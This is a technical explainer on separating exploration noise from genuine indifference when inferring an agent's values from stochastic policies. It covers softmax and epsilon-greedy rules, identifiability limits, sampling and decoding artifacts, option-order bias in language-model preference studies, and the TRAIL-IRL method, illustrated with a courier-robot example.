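# Separating exploration noise from genuine indifference when inferring values from stochastic policies

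## Why action probabilities do not by themselves reveal values

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A stochastic policy gives more than one action a nonzero probability in some states, so an agent may act differently each time it is in the same situation. Economists and computer scientists both try to infer an agent's goals from such behaviour. Economists call this the structural estimation of dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats them as two approaches to one problem. One application it describes is a model behind Google Maps, which researchers fitted to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

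Many different sets of values can produce the same action probabilities, which is easy to check using a small example with a known answer.

### A courier robot with a known price

Suppose engineers train a courier robot on a reward that takes away one point for every minute of a delivery and two points for every unit of battery charge. The *action value* of a route, usually written $Q$, is the expected total reward after taking it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it more generally as the expected return from taking an action and then following the policy. The courier's delivery ends the episode, so nothing comes afterwards, and

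$$Q = -\text{minutes} - 2 \times \text{battery units}.$$

The robot can take a ring road or go over a hill. The ring road takes 10 minutes and uses 3 battery units, so its value is −16. The hill route always uses 5 battery units. On a clear day it takes 6 minutes, and its value is also −16. On a busy day it takes 9 minutes, and its value is −19. The *value gap*, the difference between two action values, is therefore zero on a clear day and 3 in favour of the ring road on a busy day.

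An agent's *exchange rate* between two goods is the amount of one that it gives up for a unit of the other. The courier robot's rate is 2 minutes per battery unit. On a clear day the hill route saves 4 minutes and uses 2 extra units, which matches that rate exactly, so the robot is *indifferent*, meaning its value gap is zero. Someone who didn't know the reward but knew that the robot was indifferent on clear days could divide 4 by 2 to recover the rate. This makes it tempting to search an agent's behaviour for even splits.

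The comparisons are easier to make with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities. A 50/50 split has log-odds of 0, and a 95/5 split has log-odds of $\ln 19$, or about 2.94.

### Two rules that produce random choices

An agent that only maximises reward does not need to randomise. Murphy notes that every finite decision problem of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and Rawat and Rust add that, outside special cases, only one action attains the maximum. So when an agent's choices vary, the actions may be equally good, but the variation usually comes from something else in the training or the data.

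A *softmax policy* (also called Boltzmann exploration) makes better actions more likely, by a degree that depends on a *temperature* $\tau$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

In a softmax policy, the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in their values divided by the temperature. A low temperature makes the policy nearly deterministic and a high one makes it nearly uniform.

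An *epsilon-greedy* policy takes the best action except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, when it draws uniformly from all $n$ actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/n & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action} \\ \varepsilon/n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An action's probability never falls below the *floor* of $\varepsilon/n$, however bad the action becomes. Definitions of $\varepsilon$-greedy vary, though. Rawat and Rust describe a version that explores only among the suboptimal actions. With two routes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their version gives a 90/10 split, while the formula above gives 95/5.

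### What a 50/50 split can mean

Suppose each route appears in half of the logged busy-day trips. An analyst who takes this for indifference will conclude that the 1 minute saved by the hill route exactly offsets the 2 extra battery units it uses. This values each battery unit at half a minute, a quarter of the true figure.

Under softmax, equal values produce an even split at any temperature, and on a clear day it would have been correct to infer equal values from that split. But on the busy day the values differ by 3, and a nearly or exactly even split can still arise in several ways. The temperature may be very high. At $\tau = 300$, the log-odds are 0.01 and the robot takes the ring road 50.25% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 trips for that difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. Or the robot may be running with $\varepsilon = 1$, in which case it chooses uniformly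 at random regardless of the values.

The remaining possibility is that the probabilities come from pooling robots that never randomise. If one robot always takes the ring road and another always takes the hill, their pooled logs average 50/50, although neither robot is anywhere near indifferent. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes this distinction in human subjects, separating different people choosing differently from one person choosing differently on different occasions. It adds that random choice data cannot test expected utility theory without a model of where the randomness comes from.

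### What a 95/5 split can mean

Under softmax, a lopsided 95/5 split is more informative, but it fixes the value gap between the two actions only relative to the temperature, at $2.94\tau$. For the courier, that gap is worth about three minutes of delivery time at $\tau = 1$, less than two seconds at $\tau = 0.01$, and nearly half an hour at $\tau = 10$.

Under epsilon-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, a 95/5 split does not limit the size of the gap between the actions' values. Murphy illustrates this with six states whose gaps run from 0.1 to 8. The table below applies the same gaps to the courier by varying how long the hill route takes. The last column gives the price an analyst would infer if they mistook the epsilon-greedy robot for a softmax robot at temperature 1. The analyst solves $(m - 10) + 2p = 2.94$, where $m$ is the hill route's time in minutes and $p$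 is the price.

| Hill route (minutes) | True value gap | Ring road, softmax, $\tau = 1$ | Ring road, epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Price wrongly inferred from epsilon-greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.95 | 3.37 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.95 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 14 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.95 | −0.53 |

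The robot's true trade-off rate between time and battery charge is 2 in every row. The negative figure in the bottom row would mean that the robot was willing to give up time to drain its battery. An analyst with all six rows would probably notice that the epsilon-greedy column is constant and suspect a probability floor, but an analyst with only one row would have no such clue. Even two actions with exactly equal value can produce a 95/5 split if the robot's code breaks ties by taking the first action in its list.

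### Different causes with identical probabilities

Knowing that a policy is softmax does not settle what its randomness means, because Rawat and Rust describe two mechanisms that lead to exactly the same formula. In the machine-learning version, training adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, so the agent maximises reward plus $\sigma$ times entropy. The best policy for this objective is a softmax policy with temperature $\sigma$.

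In the economists' version, the agent has no preference for randomness. It adds a private shock to each option's value and takes the option with the highest total, so its choices appear to vary to an observer who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) with scale $\sigma$, the observed choices again follow a softmax policy with temperature $\sigma$ and the same underlying action values. In the courier example, two robots produce logs with the same 95/5 split. One tosses a weighted coin, while the other always takes the better route based on a traffic reading that is not logged, so each of its hill trips reflects a firm preference on that day.

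Nor do the probabilities fix the values once the softmax form is granted. Log-odds give only differences, as Rawat and Rust stress, so adding 100 points to every route changes nothing an observer could detect. The scale is missing as well. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study agents whose behaviour depends only on the ratio of value to temperature, and for them a precise player in a low-stakes game is indistinguishable from an erratic player in a high-stakes one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for single agents: choices identify reward divided by temperature, and cannot identify an unknown temperature. (A price is a ratio of two such quantities, so the temperature can cancel out of it, which is some comfort.)

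*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity to the comparison labels from which developers build reward models. The log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ can be written as $\beta(v_i - v_j) + \eta$, where $v$ is reward, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison receives and $\eta$ is a default leaning unrelated to reward. For any rewards and any non-negative attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. Log-odds of 2.94 for the ring road are consistent with equal values and a default of 2.94. With attention set to 1, they are also consistent with a hill route that is better by 5 points and a default of 7.94. More labels of the same kind will not distinguish these explanations, nor will a larger model or a Bayesian prior on its own. The result depends on leaving the defaults free, so an analyst with independent grounds for restricting them is better placed to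 infer the rewards.

### When random choice counts as indifference or experimentation

Economists face this problem when people choose differently after being offered the same options again. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) lists five common explanations: noisy maximisation, systematically bounded rationality, costly information, limited attention and deliberate randomisation. It also cites Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

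Their own experiment suggests that indifference is real but explains only part of the variation in choices. They had 308 people choose among money lotteries from fifteen menus, each presented five times with no feedback in between. About a quarter behaved as consistent utility maximisers throughout, and roughly half of those showed genuine indifference between at least two options. The share whose choices fitted utility maximisation with strict preferences nearly doubled between the start and the end, to 57.5%. Indifference doesn't easily explain inconsistency that fades with practice, although a person could also settle into a habit of choosing one of two equally valued options.

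Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, turn the question into formal tests. They start from a stochastic choice function, which gives the probability of choosing each option from each possible menu. They then ask whether these probabilities could come from a transitive ranking that compares every pair of options and allows ties.

An agent's choices are *induced by indifference* if there is a ranking under which, in every menu, the agent picks each top-ranked option with positive probability and never picks any other. Such an agent randomises only among options tied for the top.

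Choice is *compatible with experimentation* if there is a ranking that meets three conditions:

- The most frequent choices in every menu are among its top-ranked options.
- If $x$ ranks strictly above $y$, then $x$ is never less probable than $y$ in a menu that holds both.
- If $x$ is more probable than $y$ in every menu that holds both and in which $y$ has any chance at all, then $x$ ranks strictly above $y$.

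This describes an agent that has a favourite but occasionally tries something worse, and tries the worst things least.

The table applies both definitions to five patterns over three options. All five come from Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples. The examples allow a range of numbers for the last two patterns, so the table uses specific numbers within that range. Each cell lists percentages in the order given in its column heading.

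| Pattern | $x$ / $y$ | $x$ / $z$ | $y$ / $z$ | $x$ / $y$ / $z$ | Induced by indifference | Compatible with experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even tie | 50/50 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 50/50/0 | Yes | Yes |
| The 99/1 case | 99/1 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 99/1/0 | Yes | Yes |
| Broken tie | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100/0 | 50/50/0 | No | No |
| Tries the second best | 95/5 | 95/5 | 95/5 | 95/5/0 | No | Yes |
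| No zeros | 50/50 | 50/50 | 60/40 | 40/35/25 | Yes | No |

In the even tie, which is the case people usually have in mind, $x$ and $y$ are equally good and $z$ is worse. In the broken tie, $x$ would have to be exactly as good as both $y$ and $z$ even though $y$ is better than $z$, which no transitive ranking allows. Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest that this agent cannot compare $x$ with the others. Such incomplete preferences are another cause of random choice.

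Suppose an agent chooses $x$ over $y$ 99% of the time. The indifference definition ranks the two equally because the agent sometimes chooses $y$. Ok and Tserenjigmid concede that a tie-breaking habit could favour $x$ this heavily, but find it more plausible that the agent strictly prefers $x$ and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. Their experimentation definition supports this reading, since its third condition requires $x$ to rank strictly above $y$. The same choice probabilities therefore satisfy both definitions but yield contradictory rankings of $x$ and $y$.

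### Why passing the indifference test is not enough

The indifference definition uses only whether each probability is zero, so it ignores the difference between 50% and 1%. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore call it a necessary but not sufficient condition. If an agent's choices fail it, something other than ties causes at least some of the randomness, but if they pass, ties are only one possible explanation. A choice function with no zero probabilities always passes, because it fits a ranking in which all options tie.

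This is a serious limitation for trained agents. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability at any temperature above zero, and an epsilon-greedy policy does so through its probability floor, so both always pass the test. The busy-day courier, with a gap of 3, passes just as the clear-day courier does with a gap of zero.

Softmax is a well-known special case in this literature. In the model that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, each option has a positive weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total for the menu. Setting the weights to $e^{Q/\tau}$ gives the softmax formula, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces softmax exploration to Luce's axiom. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the Luce model is both induced by indifference and compatible with experimentation. The indifference reading treats all the courier's routes as equally good,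 while the experimentation reading ranks them by probability, which for a softmax robot matches the order of their true values. The experimentation reading is correct here, but we can't tell that from the choice data alone.

The result holds even when some choice probabilities are zero. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) shows that whenever choices satisfy Luce's axiom, the options with a positive chance of being chosen are the best ones under some preference. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) ranks choice rules by how rational they are and finds the classical Luce model maximally rational, so a stricter standard of rationality would not settle the question either.

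Choice data can still rule out some mechanisms. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states an equivalent form of Luce's axiom, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Epsilon-greedy choice violates this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the courier takes its best route over its second best at odds of 19 to 1, but adding a third, worse route raises the odds to 28 to 1. An analyst who can vary the menu can therefore distinguish epsilon-greedy from softmax. Even then, the size of the value gap remains unknown for the epsilon-greedy robot and is known only in units of temperature for the softmax one.

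### The order of work

Inferring the courier's values from its log requires information from outside the log, and the steps must be done in order. The analyst first measures the action probabilities separately for each robot and each state, because pooling the logs can make two actions look equally likely when they are not. The analyst then examines the training process to learn whether a temperature, a minimum action probability or something else affects how values become choices. The analyst can correct for temperature and exploration only after this step, because the correction for one rule is wrong for the other.

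The analyst can then test for indifference by changing how the options compare. If the hill route goes from 6 minutes to 7, a softmax robot at temperature 1 moves from 50/50 to 73/27 in favor of the other route, while a robot with $\varepsilon = 1$ stays at 50/50. The last step is to confirm the result with another kind of evidence, such as the robot's learned value estimates.

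## Measuring a policy's action probabilities correctly

Any error in the courier's estimated action probabilities passes into the price. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show how this happens when they split the problem into two steps, first estimating the policy and then working back to a reward. For an agent that earned an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$ in training, the rewards that fit the policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

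$$R(s,a) = f(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s')],$$

where $f$ is any function of the state, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $s'$ is the next state. The courier's delivery ends the episode, so the last term drops out, and $f(s)$ cancels when we compare two routes. That leaves $\lambda$ times the log-odds. If the log-odds are wrong by 0.5, the value gap is wrong by $0.5\lambda$.

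Some of these errors are *sampling artifacts*, meaning apparent randomness or certainty that comes from how the choices were drawn, truncated, pooled or counted. Others come from counting too few choices.

### Reading the probabilities from the network

A policy network typically computes a score for each action, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two actions' logits is their log-odds, so an analyst with access to the network can run it once on a state and get the log-odds without sampling error.

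Language models choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the same way. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this to study the risk attitudes of twelve models. They offered each model a menu of investments with stated returns and risks and asked for a one-token answer, such as "A" or "B". They read the open-weight models' logits directly. For proprietary models, whose logits they couldn't see, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

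A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, including tokens that don't answer the question. If "A" gets 45%, "B" gets 15% and everything else gets 40%, the log-odds of A over B are still $\ln 3$, or 1.10, but 40% of replies won't choose either option. Buchanan and Foster therefore report the total probability on the permitted labels, which they call the completeness index. When this index is low, an analyst who discards the unusable replies is studying only the cases where the model happened to give a permitted label.

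The network's output can also differ from the agent's behaviour. An epsilon-greedy robot's exploration usually happens in separate code that overrides the network's choice, so the logits don't reflect it. If a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its chance of choosing A is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. One reading of the logits doesn't give that average, so the analyst has to sample complete responses and count how often the model chooses A.

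### Counting repeated choices

Counting works only if every choice starts from an identical state, and "identical" covers everything the policy receives as input, including memory of earlier trips. With $n$ independent choices, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in $p$ moves the log-odds by that change divided by $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

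$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| Probability of the commoner action | Log-odds | Standard error, 100 choices | Chance that 100 choices never include the rarer action | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | about 0 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.23 | about 0 | 133 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.6% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.01 | 37% | 2,525 |
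| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.16 | 90% | 25,025 |

The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is only a rough guide in the bottom two rows, where 100 choices contain an average of one rare action or fewer.

For a softmax courier at temperature 1, an analyst can estimate the exchange rate between time and battery from a hundred clear-day trips with a standard error of 0.10 minutes per battery unit. With a hundred busy-day trips, where the split is 95/5, the standard error is 0.24. Choices near an even split are therefore the most informative, but claiming indifference takes a larger sample because the analyst has to rule out every difference in value big enough to matter.

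### What a zero count does to an inferred gap

Suppose the hill route takes 12 minutes, so that the ring road is better by 6 points and the robot takes the hill about once in 400 trips. Then 78% of hundred-trip logs will contain no hill trips. For those logs, the estimated log-odds and the price are both infinite.

A common repair adds a small constant $c$ to every count. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, do this when they build a starting point for their fitting procedure:

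$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + c}{N(s) + c\,|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $N$ is a count and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This is harmless for a first guess that later steps will improve, but as a final estimate it lets the analyst's constant determine the price. With 100 ring-road trips and no hill trips, $c = 1$ gives log-odds of 4.62 and a price of 1.31. Setting $c = 0.5$ gives 5.30 and 1.65, and $c = 0.01$ gives 9.21 and 3.61. The true price is 2.

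Leaving out the logs with zeros is no better. The largest finite log-odds that a hundred trips can produce are $\ln 99$, or about 4.60, so every remaining log gives an estimate below the gap of 6.

A zero count does support a lower bound. If the robot took the hill more than 3% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding it on all hundred trips. The log-odds are therefore probably at least 3.5 and the hill's penalty at least 0.74, but the count sets no upper limit on either.

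### Decoding settings in language models

Suppose that a language model dispatches the courier, and that its logits for the two routes equal the routes' values. Whoever runs the model usually sets a *decoding temperature* $T$, which is separate from the training temperature and divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 0.7$, log-odds of 1 become 1.43, so a 73% probability rises to 81%. On a busy day, the dispatcher's gap of 3 looks like 4.29, which gives a price of 2.64. The clear-day split stays at 50/50 whatever the temperature.

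An analyst who knows $T$ can undo this by multiplying the observed log-odds by $T$. Truncation is harder to repair. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, while *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.9, a dispatcher that gives the ring road 95% and the hill 5% never chooses the hill, because the ring road alone reaches 90%. The logged frequencies are 100/0, and further sampling will not recover the 5%.

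Temperature and top-p can also interact. With top-p at 0.9 and $T = 1$, an 88/12 split keeps both options. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.7, the split becomes 94.5/5.5, and truncation then removes the second option. A softmax policy that would pass Ok and Tserenjigmid's indifference test can then fail it, because truncation sets some of the policy's positive probabilities to zero.

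### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a language model always takes the token with the highest logit, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits, and fast software picks the order based on the shape of the batch. The small difference changes the output when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits.

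Rounding alone is an incomplete explanation, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab. The computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user doesn't control which batch a request lands in. Fixing the random seed doesn't help with this, since it controls only the sampling. (It can also do harm: a hundred draws that all restart from one seed may be a hundred copies of a single draw.)

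In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the probabilities. They ran ten exam questions fifty times each through four open-weight models, alongside changing sets of other questions. For each of the ten most likely tokens at every step, they recorded the difference between its highest and lowest probability across the runs. About 90% of these differences were below 0.01%, and roughly 1% reached 5%.

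Most of the large ranges were for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a softmax is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1, so the same change in a logit moves a 50% probability far more than a 99% one. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size and barely depended on the model or the hardware. They tested only single-processor runs in the BF16 number format.

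The number format makes a considerable difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the top token's probability was about 0.002 to 0.005 for runs on two or four processors in BF16, and below 0.001 in FP16, which keeps more digits.

These disturbances are usually small next to counting error. At $p = 0.5$, a standard deviation of 0.004 in the probability is 0.016 in log-odds, and an analyst would need more than 15,000 draws to get counting error that low. A range of 5%, however, shifts the log-odds by 0.2, as much as the standard error from a hundred draws.

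Temperature-zero output is poor evidence of preference, whether or not it varies between runs. A model with a 51/49 split between two answers will normally give the same one every time, which looks like certainty. If the answer varies, the top two logits were very close at some point, but in a long reply that point may have been a choice between two phrasings well before the decision.

### The order of the options

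Some language models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever is labelled "A". Researchers often show each pair of options in both orders and average the results, so that this bias favours neither option. But averaging also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, because it scores exactly 50/50 on every pair.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, swapped the order, and pooled the counts before fitting utilities. In an appendix, they treat a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's results give this some support. They found that moving an option can change the value a model attaches to it, but that this affects choices only near indifference.

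An always-first pattern shows only that the value gap is smaller than the lean. Suppose the dispatcher's lean towards the first-listed route is worth 5 units of log-odds. On a busy day, the dispatcher takes the ring road 99.97% of the time when it is listed first and 12% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 56%, which has log-odds of 0.24 and implies a price of 0.62. The dispatcher's preference has not changed, but averaging the probabilities moves the estimate of it towards an even split.

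Averaging the log-odds avoids this. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-odds for the ring road when it comes first and second, and the lean adds a constant in one order and subtracts it in the other, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad \text{lean} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}.$$

Here $L_1 = 8$ and $L_2 = -2$, so the gap is 3 and the price is 2, which is correct. The method needs logits or many draws, because counting actions in a small sample can't measure log-odds of 8.

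Recent measurements suggest that the squeeze is often substantial. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a person's and a model's description of a product, paper or film. In the 27 runs that recorded position, which date from January 2025 and used older models, the share of items that a model decided by order alone ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. One model took the first text 92% of the time in one run, and another took the second 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B chose the model-written text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where it gave the same answer in both orders. Removing the order-decided items also removes the closest calls, so 83% isn't the true figure either. Żatuchin instead recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling the squeeze.

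Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, also report that models choose the first option too often, in an audit of 113,472 shopping choices at a decoding temperature of 0.7. They gave one of two matched products a sales cue, such as a best-seller claim, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. In six cue conditions, models chose the cued product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium needed to bring that rate down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates near certainty therefore did little to distinguish weak cues from strong ones, as expected from the standard error. They balanced the order of the products at every price, and they caution that the 50% point describes choices averaged over both orders and shouldn't generally be read as indifference.

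Averages can hide the effect of answer order on individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test that gave the model every question with its answer options in three rotations. Using a single rotation misstated the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items, changing the order of the options was enough to switch the model between answering and declining.

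*CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible position effects across 17 models on ten-option questions, with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, between 0.05 and 0.09. The same caution applies here because the analysis pooled all 17 models, so opposite position biases in different models could have cancelled out.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lean comes from an option's position or its label. An analyst can tell the two apart by varying the labels independently of position, for instance by listing option B above option A. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy when a model's provider returns text without probabilities.

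### Pooling over hidden inputs

An even split can also come from a policy that has a firm preference every time it chooses, if the preference depends on something missing from the log. Suppose half the courier's parcels are fragile. The ring road is cobbled, so the robot has to slow down when carrying a fragile parcel, which adds 6 minutes. On a busy day the ring road is better by 3 points for ordinary parcels and worse by 3 points for fragile ones. The robot takes it 95% of the time with ordinary parcels and 5% of the time with fragile ones.

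A log that lists the standard route times but omits the parcel type shows a 50/50 split. Reading that split as indifference again implies that the robot values a battery unit at half a minute, when it has valued one at 2 minutes throughout. Longer logs make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it. For a language model, the missing input might be a developer instruction, the date or an earlier turn in the conversation.

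If the analyst can group the choices, by day or by customer, hidden inputs will show up as differences between groups that are larger than chance allows. In Żatuchin's data, the results for different pairings of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as independent trials would, and more than seven times as much for films. A regression that counted every item separately found a highly significant tendency for models to prefer their own text (0.135 log-odds, with a standard error of 0.034), but a test that treated each pairing as the unit gave a p-value of 0.14. The formula $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ assumes the choices are independent, and when they come in clusters the real standard error can be several times larger.

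### Separating preferences from randomness with TRAIL-IRL

Agents in the same log may differ both in what they value and in how consistently they act on it. A method that models only differences in values will represent differences in consistency as extra preferences. TRAIL-IRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, models both. It assumes $K$ reward classes and $H$ temperature classes, with each agent's *trajectory* (its sequence of states and actions) coming from one of the $K \times H$ combinations, and it doesn't need the trajectories to be labeled in advance.

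Behaviour across several states can distinguish a different price from a different temperature, provided that something fixes the scale of the reward. In the courier example, that scale is one point per minute. A robot with a price of 2 and a temperature of 1 takes the ring road 95% of the time on busy days, and so does a robot with a price of 5 and a temperature of 3. On clear days, the first robot takes the ring road half the time and the second takes it 88% of the time.

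Zhu and colleagues prove that the distribution of long enough trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures, the number of classes and their proportions, apart from the order in which one lists the classes. The proof relies on these conditions:

- The analyst knows how actions lead from state to state, the discount factor and the features that make up the reward.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
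- Rewards average zero across the actions in each state and have a fixed overall size, which removes the changes to reward that leave behaviour unaltered.
- All $K \times H$ combinations occur, and no two reward or temperature classes are the same.

With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, a length of $2KH|\mathcal{S}| - 1$ steps is enough to ensure that no mixture with the same number of components and a single shared temperature can reproduce the same behaviour. All of this assumes softmax policies, so it does not rule out mistaking an epsilon-greedy agent for a softmax one.

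In Zhu and colleagues' simulations on an 80-state grid with two rewards and two temperatures, the length of each trajectory mattered much more for classification than the number of trajectories. They scored classification with an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With 10 steps per trajectory, increasing the number of trajectories from 50 to 300 more than halved the error in the rewards but raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.34. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the score was 0.97. Even at 1,000 steps, the score fell to 0.63 with three temperatures and 0.46 with four.

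They then applied the method to the autumn migration of white storks, using 140 yearly tracks from 79 birds. The best-scoring model had four reward classes and three temperatures. Younger birds tended to fall in a class that heads southwest, and older birds in one that stays in the north. Within a reward class, birds assigned higher temperatures flew in less consistent directions.

The evidence for more than one temperature is strong. The best single-temperature model scored 179 points worse than the best model overall on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The number of reward classes is much less certain, since three classes scored only 1.75 points worse than four.

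The stork data also fall well outside the theorem's conditions. For a map with 7,893 cells, the sufficient length is 189,431 steps, while the tracks average about 74. Shorter tracks might be enough, but classification was also poor in simulations with 50 to 100 steps. The theorem also requires all twelve combinations to occur, and three are practically empty. Finally, the model leaves out weather, so a bird that responds sensibly to wind could look like one with a high temperature, for the same reason that the courier with fragile parcels looked indifferent.

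### Checks for each artifact

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few choices | Convert the standard error of the log-odds into a range for the price, and collect more choices if the range is too wide to be useful. |
| Zero counts | Recalculate the price with two different smoothing constants. If it moves, report only the bound. |
| Randomness added outside the network | In a few states, compare the network's probabilities with counted choices. |
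| Decoding temperature | Sample at two temperatures. The log-odds multiplied by $T$ should agree. |
| Top-k or top-p truncation | Switch both off and see whether options with zero counts reappear. |
| Repeated random seed | Change the seed for every draw, and confirm that the draws differ. |
| Numerical variation | Read the same state alone and in batches of several sizes. If the spread matters, use higher precision or the batch-invariant software that, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving systems have begun to adopt. |
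| Option order | Tabulate each order separately and average the log-odds. Opposite answers in the two orders mean that the lean exceeds the gap. |
| Hidden inputs | Save one complete state and replay it many times. A 95/5 replay of a 50/50 log points to pooling. |
| Agents with different temperatures | Fit models with one temperature and with several, and compare how well they predict trajectories that neither has seen. |

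## Finding out how training produced the randomness

The courier's 95/5 busy-day split could come from a softmax policy, from exploration at a fixed rate, or from training that stopped before the robot had finished learning. To find out which, an analyst has to read the training code, the configuration file and the logs.

### What to look for in the records

- The rule that turns the network's output into an action, in training and again in deployment. The two often differ, and the analyst needs whichever one produced the logged choices.
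- The exploration schedule, which gives the value of $\varepsilon$ at each point in training.
- The entropy coefficient, which sets how much the agent earned for being random. If it is zero, the objective did not reward randomness.
- The penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, usually an earlier version of the same model. Configuration files tend to call its weight $\beta$ or the KL coefficient, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two policies are.
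- Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at several points in training, ideally including one from before training began.
- Counts of how often training visited each state.

Engineers often don't keep the last two. A record of the policy's entropy can partly replace them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends logging entropy from the first step, which takes two lines of code.

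### Where each algorithm adds randomness

| Algorithm | Source of randomness in training | Usual rule in deployment | What the log-odds between two actions reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Epsilon-greedy choice | Small $\varepsilon$, or always the best action | $\varepsilon$, the number of actions and which action ranks first |
| PPO without an entropy bonus | Sampling from the network's softmax | Sampling, or the most probable action | Value gap, starting odds, length of training and visits to the state |
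| PPO with an entropy bonus | The same, plus a reward for randomness | The same | Eventually, the value gap divided by a temperature |
| Soft actor-critic | Sampling from a policy that earns entropy at every step | Sampling, or the centre of the distribution | A value gap that includes future entropy, divided by a temperature |
| Language-model training with a reference penalty | Sampling text | Sampling under the decoding settings | The reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$ |

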